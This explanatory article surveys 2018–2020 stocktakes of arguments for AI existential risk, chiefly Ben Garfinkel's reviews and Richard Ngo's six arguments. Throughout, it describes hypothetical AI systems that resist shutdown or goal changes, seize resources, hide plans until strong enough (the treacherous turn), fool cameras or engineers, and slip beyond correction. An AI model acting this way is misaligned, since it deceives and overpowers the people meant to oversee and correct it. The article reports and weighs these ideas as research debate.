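# The 2019–2020 stocktakes of arguments for AI risk

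## The classic argument and the part the intelligence explosion played in it

Philosophers and AI safety researchers use "AI risk" to mean the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills off humanity or permanently takes control of the future away from humans. Until the mid-2010s, very few people had published arguments for worrying about this. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018) named two main sources: the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The classic argument is the case these sources share. It centres on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capability rises very fast.

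Between late 2018 and mid-2020, several researchers re-examined this case and the newer ones that had developed around it. They wrote stocktakes, which are texts that list, sort or review the arguments for AI risk. At the time, growing numbers of effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, were moving into AI work. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know whether the reasons that had first drawn them in still held.

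### The argument in steps

1. A research project builds an AI system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks.
2. The system turns that ability on AI research itself, and its capability climbs far past the human level within a very short time.
3. It pursues a goal that leaves out part of what people value.
4. That goal, like almost any other, gives the system reason to gather resources and power and to keep itself running.
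5. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the system is too strong for people to correct it or switch it off.

This list condenses the argument, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom hedged more than it shows. The argument is close to what Garfinkel called the standard disaster scenario, in which a single system makes a massive jump in capability, receives a simple goal from its makers, and pursues it on its own in ways they never intended.

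The usual illustration is a paperclip factory whose owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, then watches it take over the world's resources to make paperclips. Garfinkel called this a toy example. It is meant to show only that the disaster requires no malice. In Yudkowsky's wording, "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", because it can use the atoms you are made of.

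### What the machine would want

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argued that a mind could combine nearly any amount of that skill with nearly any final goal. One can imagine a highly intelligent machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi forever.

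The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would not necessarily see what is right. Bostrom could accept that moral facts exist, and even that grasping them would move any fully rational agent, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. In 2016 Yudkowsky presented the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan as a numbered list of statements and asked which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

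Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, so it leaves open which ones people will build. Bostrom partly addressed this by asserting that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to give a machine than anything like human values. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, worked through a case where the builders mean well. The researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and take that happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine, while weak, can produce smiles only by doing things people like, but once superhuman it could satisfy the same recogniser by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. He compared this with a story about an Army neural network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to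 tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky noted that the story may be apocryphal, and Hibbard replied that the comparison does not carry over to reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in general.

The argument that AI systems would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even without a fear of death, the pi machine has reason to avoid being turned off, because it would then compute fewer digits, and to acquire extra computers, because it would then compute more. It also has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would not compute pi if it no longer cared about it. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because an agent can have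 good instrumental reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as people do when they file their tax returns. He also listed exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal.

### How fast, and why

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines, and those would design better ones still. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from this reasoning.

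Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compared the self-improvement loop to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reactor would sustain a reaction depended on how many further fissions each fission caused on average. Yudkowsky asked readers to compare an AI system in which each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it triggers 1.0006. The first chain stops after about 1,700 improvements, while the expected total for the second has no limit. Slow and steady work by researchers could therefore carry a system across the threshold with little sign of it in the earlier trend. In a 2008 post that Sammy Martin quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Yudkowsky also argued that self-improvement should either peter out or "go FOOM", because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right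 strength.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. His model, as Katja Grace summarised it for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), comes down to one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

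Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with a given effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached the human level, at first because more money and people would go into the work, and later, past a point he called crossover, because the system would drive most of its own improvement. How fast intelligence then grows depends largely on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant while effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one.

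A discontinuity is a sudden jump from the earlier trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) measures the size of a jump in years of ordinary progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) In 2007, computer chess jumped ahead by a little over five years of ordinary progress. In an intelligence explosion, each step comes only a little faster than the last, so it is not strictly a discontinuity, but it could look much like one to people living through it.

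### Why nobody could correct the machine

Bostrom argued that the fastest project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete domination of the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers discussed whether the United States had such an advantage just after it built the atomic bomb. One thought a government without scruples could have used its few bombs to rule the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans.

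A system without such a lead has a reason to wait for one. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it pleases the sponsor by answering questions helpfully and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better. It acts at once if it can already overpower everyone, and otherwise it may hide the plan until it can. The evidence would mislead the people in charge, because every increase in intelligence so far has made the system safer and more useful, and the last round of tests looks as good as the ones before.

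These ideas formed one argument largely because of the intelligence explosion, which explains why a single system would get so far ahead of everybody else and why its makers would have so little time to find out what they had built. Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 chapter that if intelligence can jump, programmers cannot rely on monitoring a system against its will, rewriting it or threatening it with force. They have to get its goals right on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He summed this up as "The first AI must be Friendly", by which he meant that it must not want to hurt people.

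He thought sharp jumps were likely, but he also assumed them because he considered that the cautious engineering choice. He wanted plans that would leave nobody worse off if no jump came. So even in 2008 the intelligence explosion was partly a forecast and partly a design standard, and evidence against a jump weakens the forecast more than the standard.

Paul Christiano, later one of the best-known alignment researchers, was already considering the parts of the argument separately in the 2014 reading group. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. He noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project with a modest fraction of the world's output. In 2019, Tom Adamczewski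 examined which steps of the argument fail without a discontinuity.

### Doubts before 2019

The economist Robin Hanson had questioned sudden takeoff before the stocktakes did. He debated it online with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and their exchange later filled a book of more than 700 pages. Hanson asked why the explosion argument did not apply equally to other tools that help people make better tools, such as the self-improving set of computer tools that Douglas Engelbart had proposed. When Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence*, he again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

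Grace rebuilt Bostrom's chapter on takeoff as a ten-step argument for her reading group and told its members that she did not think it held. She objected mainly to the part about crossover, and used Google to show how far off crossover might be. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Its staff search for perhaps two minutes a day, so they save about 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to notice. A project would have to supply a large share of its own inputs before the loop mattered much, and Bostrom's chapter gave no figures for when that would happen.

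In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (February 2018), Grace complained that years of debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence had been shared only in private conversations. She had started a written collection of the reasons to expect a jump, which became the AI Impacts page. Across all technologies, AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. It examined the arguments that AI would differ from other technologies and found none of them convincing. Yudkowsky, for example, had pointed out that humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees despite having very similar brains. AI Impacts replied that evolution had not been selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, so the gap shows little about what happens when researchers aim at those things directly. On self-improvement, it observed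 that feedback loops are common in the world and very rarely come to dominate it. It still considered the question open and listed what would change its mind, including quantitative models that predicted very fast growth.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the more constructive case the same month. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AGI first, and that will already transform the world. His "slow" takeoff was still fast by ordinary standards. He expected AI capable of producing 50 percent economic growth to arrive only some years before AI capable of producing 100 percent.

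### What deep learning changed

Most of the classic texts were written before deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, came to dominate AI in the 2010s. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) compared early researchers' faith in layered neural networks to alchemy. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers test a "seed AI", a program that goes on to improve itself, in a closed environment before releasing it.

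Machine learning reverses part of this story, as Garfinkel pointed out. In the classic scenario, developers build a very capable system and then give it a goal. In machine learning, they start with a goal or some source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as the feedback shapes its behaviour. This gives them a chance to catch mistakes early, but it does not eliminate the problem. Hibbard's smile-recogniser was also trained, and it failed because the machine's circumstances later changed.

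Yudkowsky, who coined "seed AI" in 1998, also revised his account. In a 2017 passage quoted in Martin's essay, he wrote that he would now talk about "capability gain" in general, with self-improvement as only one input. Go-playing programs had just improved impressively fast without anything he would call a seed AI.

The stocktakes followed, in this order:

- **2018:** Garfinkel, a talk in London reviewing the published case for working on AI.
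- **January 2019:** Richard Ngo, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, which separates six arguments.
- **March 2019 onwards:** Wei Dai, a list of sources of AI risk.
- **May 2019:** Tom Adamczewski, an account of how the arguments had shifted.
- **August 2019:** Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, a map of the hypotheses in dispute among alignment researchers.
- **July 2020:** Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long interview in which Garfinkel returns to the case.

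## Ben Garfinkel's reviews of the published case, 2018 and 2020

Garfinkel gave his 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, when the movement had not yet committed heavily to AI. Open Philanthropy, its leading grant-maker, put about 5 percent of its grants into AI risk, and most respondents to community surveys ranked another cause first. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was already recommending the field.

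### Importance without leverage

Garfinkel started with the argument he thought people found intuitive: effects on future generations matter most, technology will change the world those generations live in, and AI will probably change it more than almost any other technology, so anyone who cares about the future should work on AI. He largely agreed with the premises but did not think the conclusion followed. An Englishman in 1780 could have known that industry was about to transform everything and still have had no idea how to make the world of 2018 better. The Englishman would have lacked leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way and that will then stay foreseeably good or bad far into the future.

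In the July 2020 interview, Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours asked what the Englishman might have tried. Garfinkel suggested helping inventions spread faster or helping a better country take the lead, but noted that England's dominance had faded within 200 years. He named one case that was more hopeful, genetic engineering. As Lempel recalled it, scientists met in the 1970s to agree on ethical rules before the technology had much effect, and some of those norms have lasted, though parts are now out of date.

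The best reply came from a reader named Elliot in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question thread Garfinkel opened after the interview came out. Elliot argued that the comparison with earlier revolutions is weaker the faster AI progresses. If the first AGI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who influenced its design will have had an enormous influence on the future. Garfinkel agreed, and explained that early farmers could not steer the agricultural revolution because they lived in many rival communities and none could make the others hold back. If farming gave an edge, some group would take it up, and the rest had to follow or lose influence. A single group with a large lead in AI might avoid that pressure, and its values might last longer in software than customs do among people. The leverage objection is therefore weakest in the sudden, concentrated scenario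 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, and much of its force depends on how likely that scenario is.

### Instability, lock-in and accidents

The talk then turned to three more specific reasons for thinking that AI offers leverage.

One is instability. Countries will compete over AI, which could shift the balance of power, favour attack over defence or cause a crisis to escalate by accident, and any of these might lead to a war between great powers. Garfinkel found this plausible, but so badly under-researched that nobody knew whether AI would be destabilising at all. He also argued, in a point he admitted was callous, that a war that is mid-sized by historical standards may not change the long-run future much. In the interview he added that someone whose main concern is war should compare AI with hypersonic missiles, US–China relations and who wins elections.

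Another is lock-in, where a decision or outcome stays very hard to reverse for a very long time. The US Constitution and the result of the Second World War are the usual examples. Garfinkel replied that very little has lasted for many centuries apart from the major religions, and that people could rarely have predicted which arrangements would turn out well. He thought it unlikely that anyone would make irreversible decisions about AI soon.

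The talk treated lock-in as one concern. *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck that accompanied the interview, separated out a nearly opposite concern, which Garfinkel called a "bad attractor state". The danger is that technology pushes all societies in the same direction, whatever anyone chooses. Farming societies had more hierarchy and forced labour than the foragers before them, though nobody had planned it. If human labour loses most of its value, the economic conditions that helped democracy spread might disappear. Countries could perhaps resist that pressure by coordinating globally, but Garfinkel questioned whether they could do so indefinitely.

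The remaining case is accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, describes known safety problems in AI systems, which may get worse as the systems gain power and responsibility. Garfinkel found little beyond the classic argument to suggest that such problems could end civilisation. Hardly any sceptical experts had answered that argument point by point, and most AI researchers who heard a summary seemed to find it implausible. He thought people should take their reaction seriously.

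He also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Machine learning systems can recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can write down exactly how to do either. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can answer that learning what people want is different from wanting it. On that view, the problem is getting the system to adopt the right goal, whereas in the paperclip story the problem is specifying that goal.

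### Justification drift

Towards the end of the talk, Garfinkel warned about what he called justification drift, in which a community stays interested in AI while its stated reasons change. He compared this to a "check engine light", a sign of possible motivated reasoning that should make people more self-critical but doesn't prove that the new reasons are bad.

Garfinkel had several reasons to expect errors in the arguments. AI is fun to talk about, and calling it the world's most important problem is pleasingly contrarian. Sceptical AI researchers rarely took the time to explain their doubts, and people outside the field worried about sounding ignorant. Nobody can check an effect on the distant future. In 2020 he added that another habit made errors hard to find, because people who noticed a missing step in an argument tended to assume that somebody had already filled it in, perhaps in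 a private Google document, and so didn't mention it.

### The brain in a box

The interview that Lempel and colleagues published in July 2020 was much more detailed than the talk. Lempel and Garfinkel had first recorded it nine months earlier. Garfinkel concentrated on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments because they were the most developed and had persuaded the most people, including him. He recommended Richard Ngo's taxonomy as a guide to the other arguments.

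Garfinkel took the phrase "brain in a box" from Yudkowsky. It describes a scenario in which AI remains a collection of narrow tools with modest effects on the world until, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as good as a person at nearly everything. Garfinkel distinguished this jump from the intelligence explosion that might follow. Writers had discussed the explosion at length, but he could not recall any passage in *Superintelligence* that argued for the jump.

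As an alternative, he described a smooth expansion in which AI systems can do more human tasks each year, and individual systems slowly become more general and more independent. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already do most things far better, and many other very capable systems would exist. Eric Drexler, a colleague of his at Oxford, had suggested that very general systems might never matter much, since specialised ones often work better. Garfinkel thought the most likely future was some gradual mixture that is hard to describe.

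If progress is smooth, people can see large changes coming, as they can with climate change, even if they respond badly. They are also likely to encounter mild versions of each safety problem before severe ones, have years to learn by trial and error, and have better AI tools for checking other AI systems.

Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic texts below 10 percent, though he said the number was somewhat made up. He gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, as it did after the industrial revolution. If that happened, he put the chance that the shift would take two years or less below 5 percent. So he was open to very fast progress but doubted that the pace would change suddenly.

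People who expected a jump had two main replies. One was the evolutionary comparison with chimpanzees, which Garfinkel thought the most promising, although he knew of no treatment of it longer than about a page. The other was that if computing power is the main driver of AI progress, and matching a human brain takes only a little more than developers already use, then systems able to do all human work must be close. Since AI in 2020 was nowhere near that, progress would have to speed up sharply. Garfinkel doubted some of these steps. Critics told him he was too quick to discount arguments just because nobody had written them up.

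Lempel asked Garfinkel whether narrow systems that became very good at programming AI could quickly produce a general one. Garfinkel answered that applied science consists of many different tasks. Making better chips, for example, involves designing them, building factories and finding materials, and AI would take over these tasks piece by piece. A commenter under *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objected that Lempel had asked about programming AI and received an answer about science in general. The objection seems fair. Writing and testing software involves a narrower range of tasks than running a chip industry, so AI could take over most of it well before it takes over most of science. Garfinkel's point still applies in part, because new software also needs chips and experiments, which would limit how fast AI could improve AI.

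### Goals and capabilities in training

In the classic picture, AI capability advances independently of work on AI goals, and researchers have to work out how to give a machine the right goals before a superintelligent one arrives. Garfinkel thought this deadline was largely an illusion, because in practice developers produce goals and capabilities together. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote rules that made it both behave as if it wanted to win and play well enough to do so.

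Garfinkel gave the example of a house-cleaning robot whose developers reward it, in simulation, only for getting rid of dust. As it improves, it starts throwing away dusty valuables and ripping open cushions to reach the dust inside. In the question thread, he said the developers would notice this before the robot had learned to work a door knob. To make a robot that anyone would buy, they need a way to teach it what people care about, such as training it on human feedback. Alignment researchers work on such methods. Garfinkel concluded that progress on alignment limits how soon useful, highly capable systems can appear, which makes the problem less urgent than the deadline picture implies.

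Tasks whose results are hard to judge pose the obvious difficulty. Garfinkel raised it himself, using Paul Christiano's example of an AI city planner. He imagined an "unhappy valley" in which alignment methods are good enough to produce plans that look sensible but not good enough to prevent serious mistakes that nobody notices.

Another objection, from a commenter in Garfinkel's thread, was that close ties between goals and capabilities could make things worse. Developers might know exactly which goals they wanted but find that their methods could only produce capable systems with other goals. They would then face the same deadline. Garfinkel replied that no sane person would release a system they knew was that dangerous. He could think of two exceptions, a state that wanted a doomsday weapon as a deterrent and a group that wanted to destroy humanity, and he considered both unlikely. His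 reply assumes that people would recognise the danger, but in the city planner case they might not.

The same commenter thought GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, looked more like a general capability that had not yet been given a goal. Garfinkel disagreed. He thought the model already had a goal, which was to produce the sort of text found on the internet, and that turning it into a great novelist would mean changing its goal and its abilities together. Developers now usually train a model on a huge body of text and then train it again to behave as an assistant. This practice fits the commenter's view better than the cleaning robot does, although the later training also changes what the model can do.

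### The aeroplane windows

Garfinkel argued that even if most goals would make a capable system seize resources and resist being switched off, as instrumental convergence suggests, it does not follow that the systems people build will probably do so. He compared this to aeroplane windows. Of all the possible combinations of open and shut windows, only one has every window shut, so most possible aeroplanes have an open window. But manufacturers choose designs that work, so this cannot be used to predict whether the aeroplanes they build will have open windows. Predicting how AI systems will behave likewise requires considering the process that produces them and whether it favours harmless designs.

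Garfinkel thought developers would probably notice bad behaviour early and could correct it step by step, because a small adjustment to a neural network usually changes its behaviour only slightly. A machine that kills people for their atoms would be very far from what its developers wanted. He added that he was not an expert on how reliably such systems behave in new conditions.

The most serious reply, which is compatible with all this, is that developers select for behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour in training. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) had recently written about this under the name "mesa-optimisation", a form of inner misalignment in which a trained system ends up with goals other than those it was trained for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes,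 yet people use birth control. Lempel suggested that one reason this might happen in machines is that simple goals are easier to act on. People deciding whether to mow the lawn, for instance, don't work out what it will do for their genes.

Garfinkel admitted that he did not understand the idea well. He tentatively suggested that developers might close the gap by training for longer and in more varied conditions, including conditions designed to expose a wrong goal. His comparison is much weaker if inner misalignment is common, because developers may not be able to see a wrong goal the way a manufacturer can see an open window.

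A commenter named Ofer tested the instrumental convergence thesis by replacing the word "agent" in Bostrom's statement of it with "deep RL agent", meaning a neural network trained by reward. The thesis still seemed to hold, and Garfinkel agreed, but he thought that without further premises it only weakly suggested catastrophe. They then discussed whether Facebook's news feed could become dangerous if the company trained it with unlimited data and computing power. Garfinkel thought that a system rewarded for the length of each browsing session might cause addiction or polarisation, but would have no long-term objective because the sessions are so short. Ofer answered that Facebook also cares whether users come back next month, so it has a commercial reason to reward results over a longer period. This is a good point, because ordinary business incentives could push developers towards systems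 that plan far ahead.

The dispute continues in philosophy. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examined the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concluded that none supports a version strong enough for the argument that AI agents will disempower humanity.

### Why deception should show itself early

The idea of a treacherous turn challenges all these replies, because each relies on people noticing problems that the system may have reason to hide. Garfinkel answered that if progress is gradual, clumsy attempts at deception will come before expert ones. He cited a simulated robotic gripper that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. He also noted that children lie a great deal and keep doing so even though adults often catch them.

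Lempel asked whether AI systems might simply not lie until they were good enough to get away with it. Garfinkel thought this unlikely with so many systems in use, because people would catch some of the lies even if 90 percent succeeded. The arithmetic supports him if the attempts are independent, since the chance that 50 such attempts all succeed is about half of one percent. But copies of one model share the same training and may behave alike, and a system that can tell when it is being watched will not lie at random times. The argument is strongest for systems that misjudge their chances of getting away with a lie, which should happen less often as systems improve.

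Elliot made the related objection in the thread that an AI that had become the most powerful agent on Earth would be in a situation unlike any its developers could have trained it in, so a flaw might appear only then. Garfinkel said this would end in disaster only if promising alignment methods produced murderous systems and nobody had noticed serious problems with those methods in countless earlier training runs over several years. He doubted both, but said his confidence was closely tied to his expectation of gradual progress.

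Garfinkel also argued that, whether or not progress is gradual, the treacherous turn gives no reason to think anyone would have built a system with the goal of destroying the world. It only explains why tests might fail to reveal one.

### His verdict

Garfinkel compared himself to someone who reads a published proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. That reader can't call the theorem proved, but shouldn't conclude that it is false, because the proof might work without the assumption or someone might supply the steps. In the question thread he clarified that he accepted the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as their authors usually state them, but objected to how much people had concluded from them. By contrast, he thought the prediction of a sudden, localised burst of growth might simply be wrong.

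Garfinkel was more sympathetic to the newer arguments but thought there was too little to examine, since many of them consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. He said that people would be dissatisfied if the case for worrying about climate change depended on so little material. He gave the example of a post by Christiano that Robin Hanson had criticised. Hanson read it as a claim about principal-agent problems, which arise when someone hires an agent, such as a doctor or mechanic, whose interests differ from their own. He replied that economists had not found these problems to be worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano answered, and the exchange ended there. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later took up the question at greater length.

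Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential accident had dropped by roughly a factor of ten since he first read *Superintelligence*. In the thread he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 0.1 to 1 percent, which he knew was low for someone in the field. Most of his remaining concern came from the much simpler thought that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will be far more powerful, and the damage may grow with their power.

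He still favoured the work. His comparison with a proof doesn't fully hold here, since a hole in a proof leaves the theorem unproved, but a 1 percent risk can still be well worth spending money on. By his count in 2018, probably fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind, and he knew of no other cause that offered a sure way to improve the distant future. In 2020 he pointed out that making and marketing the animated film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than anyone had ever spent on this kind of research. He encouraged machine learning researchers who cared about the long term to go into alignment, but he would not have told someone drawn to biology to give it up for AI.

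### What early warning depends on

Garfinkel's optimism depended heavily on early warning, which helps only if a small failure appears, somebody notices it and developers fix its cause. In 2020 he had limited evidence even that such failures would appear. The gripper showed that training can produce behaviour that looks like deception, and that people can catch it. It is weak evidence about hidden goals, since a system can learn a trick that fools a camera without having a hidden goal. Garfinkel acknowledged that nobody yet had an example of the divergence that the mesa-optimisation researchers had described.

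Ofer doubted the second step. In Garfinkel's thread, Ofer imagined a news feed that kept people scrolling by making them depressed, but held back whenever Facebook's engineers might notice, and asked how confident anyone could be that the engineers would find out. Ofer thought the key question was whether a system would do something alarming before it was intelligent enough to realise that it should not cause alarm, and that nobody could be very confident either way. This seems right, because smooth progress overall doesn't determine which of these abilities would develop first.

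Garfinkel expected developers to try remedies on simple systems and adjust them as the systems became more capable. He would have been surprised if none carried over. But a remedy can stop the visible symptom without fixing the cause, and developers then lose the symptom as a warning.

All of this takes time. Garfinkel found it hard to imagine everyone missing a serious problem "if things unfold over decades", but he also thought there was a fair chance that change would eventually become radically faster. Progress could then come without sudden jumps, as he expected, and still leave people very little time to act on what they had noticed.

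## Richard Ngo's six arguments, January 2019

In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on how to make AGI beneficial. According to the programme, which Gronlund (2019) published in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, the organisers surveyed the participants and held panels on the questions that divided them most, including whether to build superintelligence at all and who or what should be in control. At a technical workshop just before the conference, three researchers debated whether future AGI systems would optimise a single long-term goal.

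Richard Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, attended the conference and noticed how varied people's reasons for caring about AI safety were. He had met several lines of thought before but had taken them for facets of one idea. About two weeks after the conference, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo 2019) separated them into six arguments, ordered roughly from most specific to most general. Ngo called them distinct in that "you can believe any one of them without believing any of the others". He added that his categories were subjective and overlapped a good deal, and that he did not necessarily endorse the arguments.

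### Three arguments about goals

*Maximisers are dangerous* is Ngo's version of the classic argument, and it starts from expected utility theory. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a score. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern breaks some plausible rule of rationality, so a superintelligent AGI should behave like a maximiser. But nobody can write down a U that describes human values precisely. From there the argument takes the classic course: a system that optimised very hard for any other U would seize control before anyone could correct it, because its intelligence would rise so quickly. Ngo allowed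 for two causes of that rise, self-improvement and more hardware, so his version can do without an intelligence explosion.

Ngo noted that Hanson and Christiano doubted that AI would improve so suddenly, while Eric Drexler and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that expected utility was relevant. The second objection is reasonable, because one can write a utility function to fit almost any behaviour. A machine that sits still all day maximises a function that gives the top score to sitting still. The theorems therefore don't show that an AGI would make ambitious plans. Shah suggested asking instead whether a system is goal-directed, which depends on how people build it.

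The *target loading problem* would remain even if somebody wrote down exactly the right goal. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an agent that tries to achieve a goal its designers have chosen. In machine learning, developers can specify rewards for only a finite number of examples. Many goals fit those examples equally well but diverge everywhere else, and a neural network may learn one that no human would have inferred. The mesa-optimisation worry that Lempel put to Garfinkel is a narrower version of this problem. Ngo credited the distinction to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He preferred the broader version because it doesn't require defining what counts as an "optimiser" inside a network, only asking which goals an observer would ascribe to the system to explain its behaviour.

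The target loading problem explains how an AI system could end up with the wrong goal. One of the other arguments is needed to explain why the result would be a catastrophe rather than a faulty product.

The *prosaic alignment problem* supplies such a step without any sudden seizure of power. Ngo took it from a blog post by Christiano, who uses "prosaic AGI" for systems that replicate human behaviour without a breakthrough in the understanding of intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

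1. Around the time they reach human level, such systems become the world's main economic actors. They run the most important corporations and earn most of the money.
2. They gain so much political influence that people can no longer agree on limits to their use.
3. Companies and countries that slow down to align their systems more closely with their values lose out to those that don't.
4. The systems' decisions become too complex for people to understand or give useful feedback on.
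5. People can then no longer correct the differences between the systems' values and their own, and most of the resources of the far future go to ends that people would not have chosen.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth step. In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up whatever the AI could do that they don't understand. Competition makes it hard to refuse. Ngo acknowledged that new methods of oversight would undermine this step, so the argument is partly a forecast that researchers won't find such methods in time.

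Ngo added that when there are many AI systems with many owners, each system might serve its own user faithfully and still come into conflict with the others, because the users want different things. He also speculated that having many systems makes it harder to align any one of them. For example, a designer might tell an AI to do what people would want if that AI had not manipulated them, but this instruction is much less useful if another AI would have manipulated them anyway.

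### Two arguments about people

The *human safety problem* would arise even if researchers solved alignment. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had followed the field since its early days, had recently argued that it would not be enough for an AI to carry out the values of one very altruistic person, because no human is safe with absolute power over the long run. Part of the reason is that power corrupts and that people behave morally partly to impress one another.

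Ngo thought a subtler version was stronger. In everyday life it makes sense to describe people as fairly rational agents with stable values, but the description stops being accurate under extreme conditions such as addiction or a bizarre moral dilemma. In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Dai asked whether the player may switch the game off, and whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical creatures live on in other copies. Moral instincts acquired in ordinary life don't settle these questions. Whoever ruled the far future would face such questions for an astronomically long time. Ngo thought that a brain running for a billion years would very likely end up with values its original owner would reject.

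One reader proposed avoiding this by having the person store a master copy of their brain, govern for 30 days, and then hand over to a fresh copy. That would prevent slow drift but discard whatever the ruler had learned. A fresh copy could still make a terrible decision within its first month, and the reader agreed that even the wisest group might do so in a strange enough situation.

The more obvious remedy is to give power to a group, but Ngo doubted that this would help much. A committee would be less erratic than one person, but as it grows it runs into the well-known problems of democracy, and he saw no reason to expect any institution to stay sound for thousands of years. But he thought AI might help people keep their values steady, and that they might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation is stable. He worried about drift into values that almost everyone would reject,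 such as wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible. He did not ask that values stay fixed, since nobody knows how much moral change to welcome.

*Misuse and vulnerabilities* covers disasters that could happen even if AI always carries out people's intentions as well as it can. Ngo listed several:

- AI that is superhuman at research could invent very destructive weapons faster than people learn to coordinate, and someone malicious or irrational could use them. Somebody might also develop a technology that destroys humanity by accident.
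- A government could use automated surveillance and enforcement to make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow, or use AI to manipulate people on a large scale.
- People could put AI in charge of a huge project, such as engineering the climate, without enough checks, and a bug could cause a catastrophe.
- Hackers could attack critical infrastructure, including the AI systems that run such projects, for example by corrupting the data those systems learn from.

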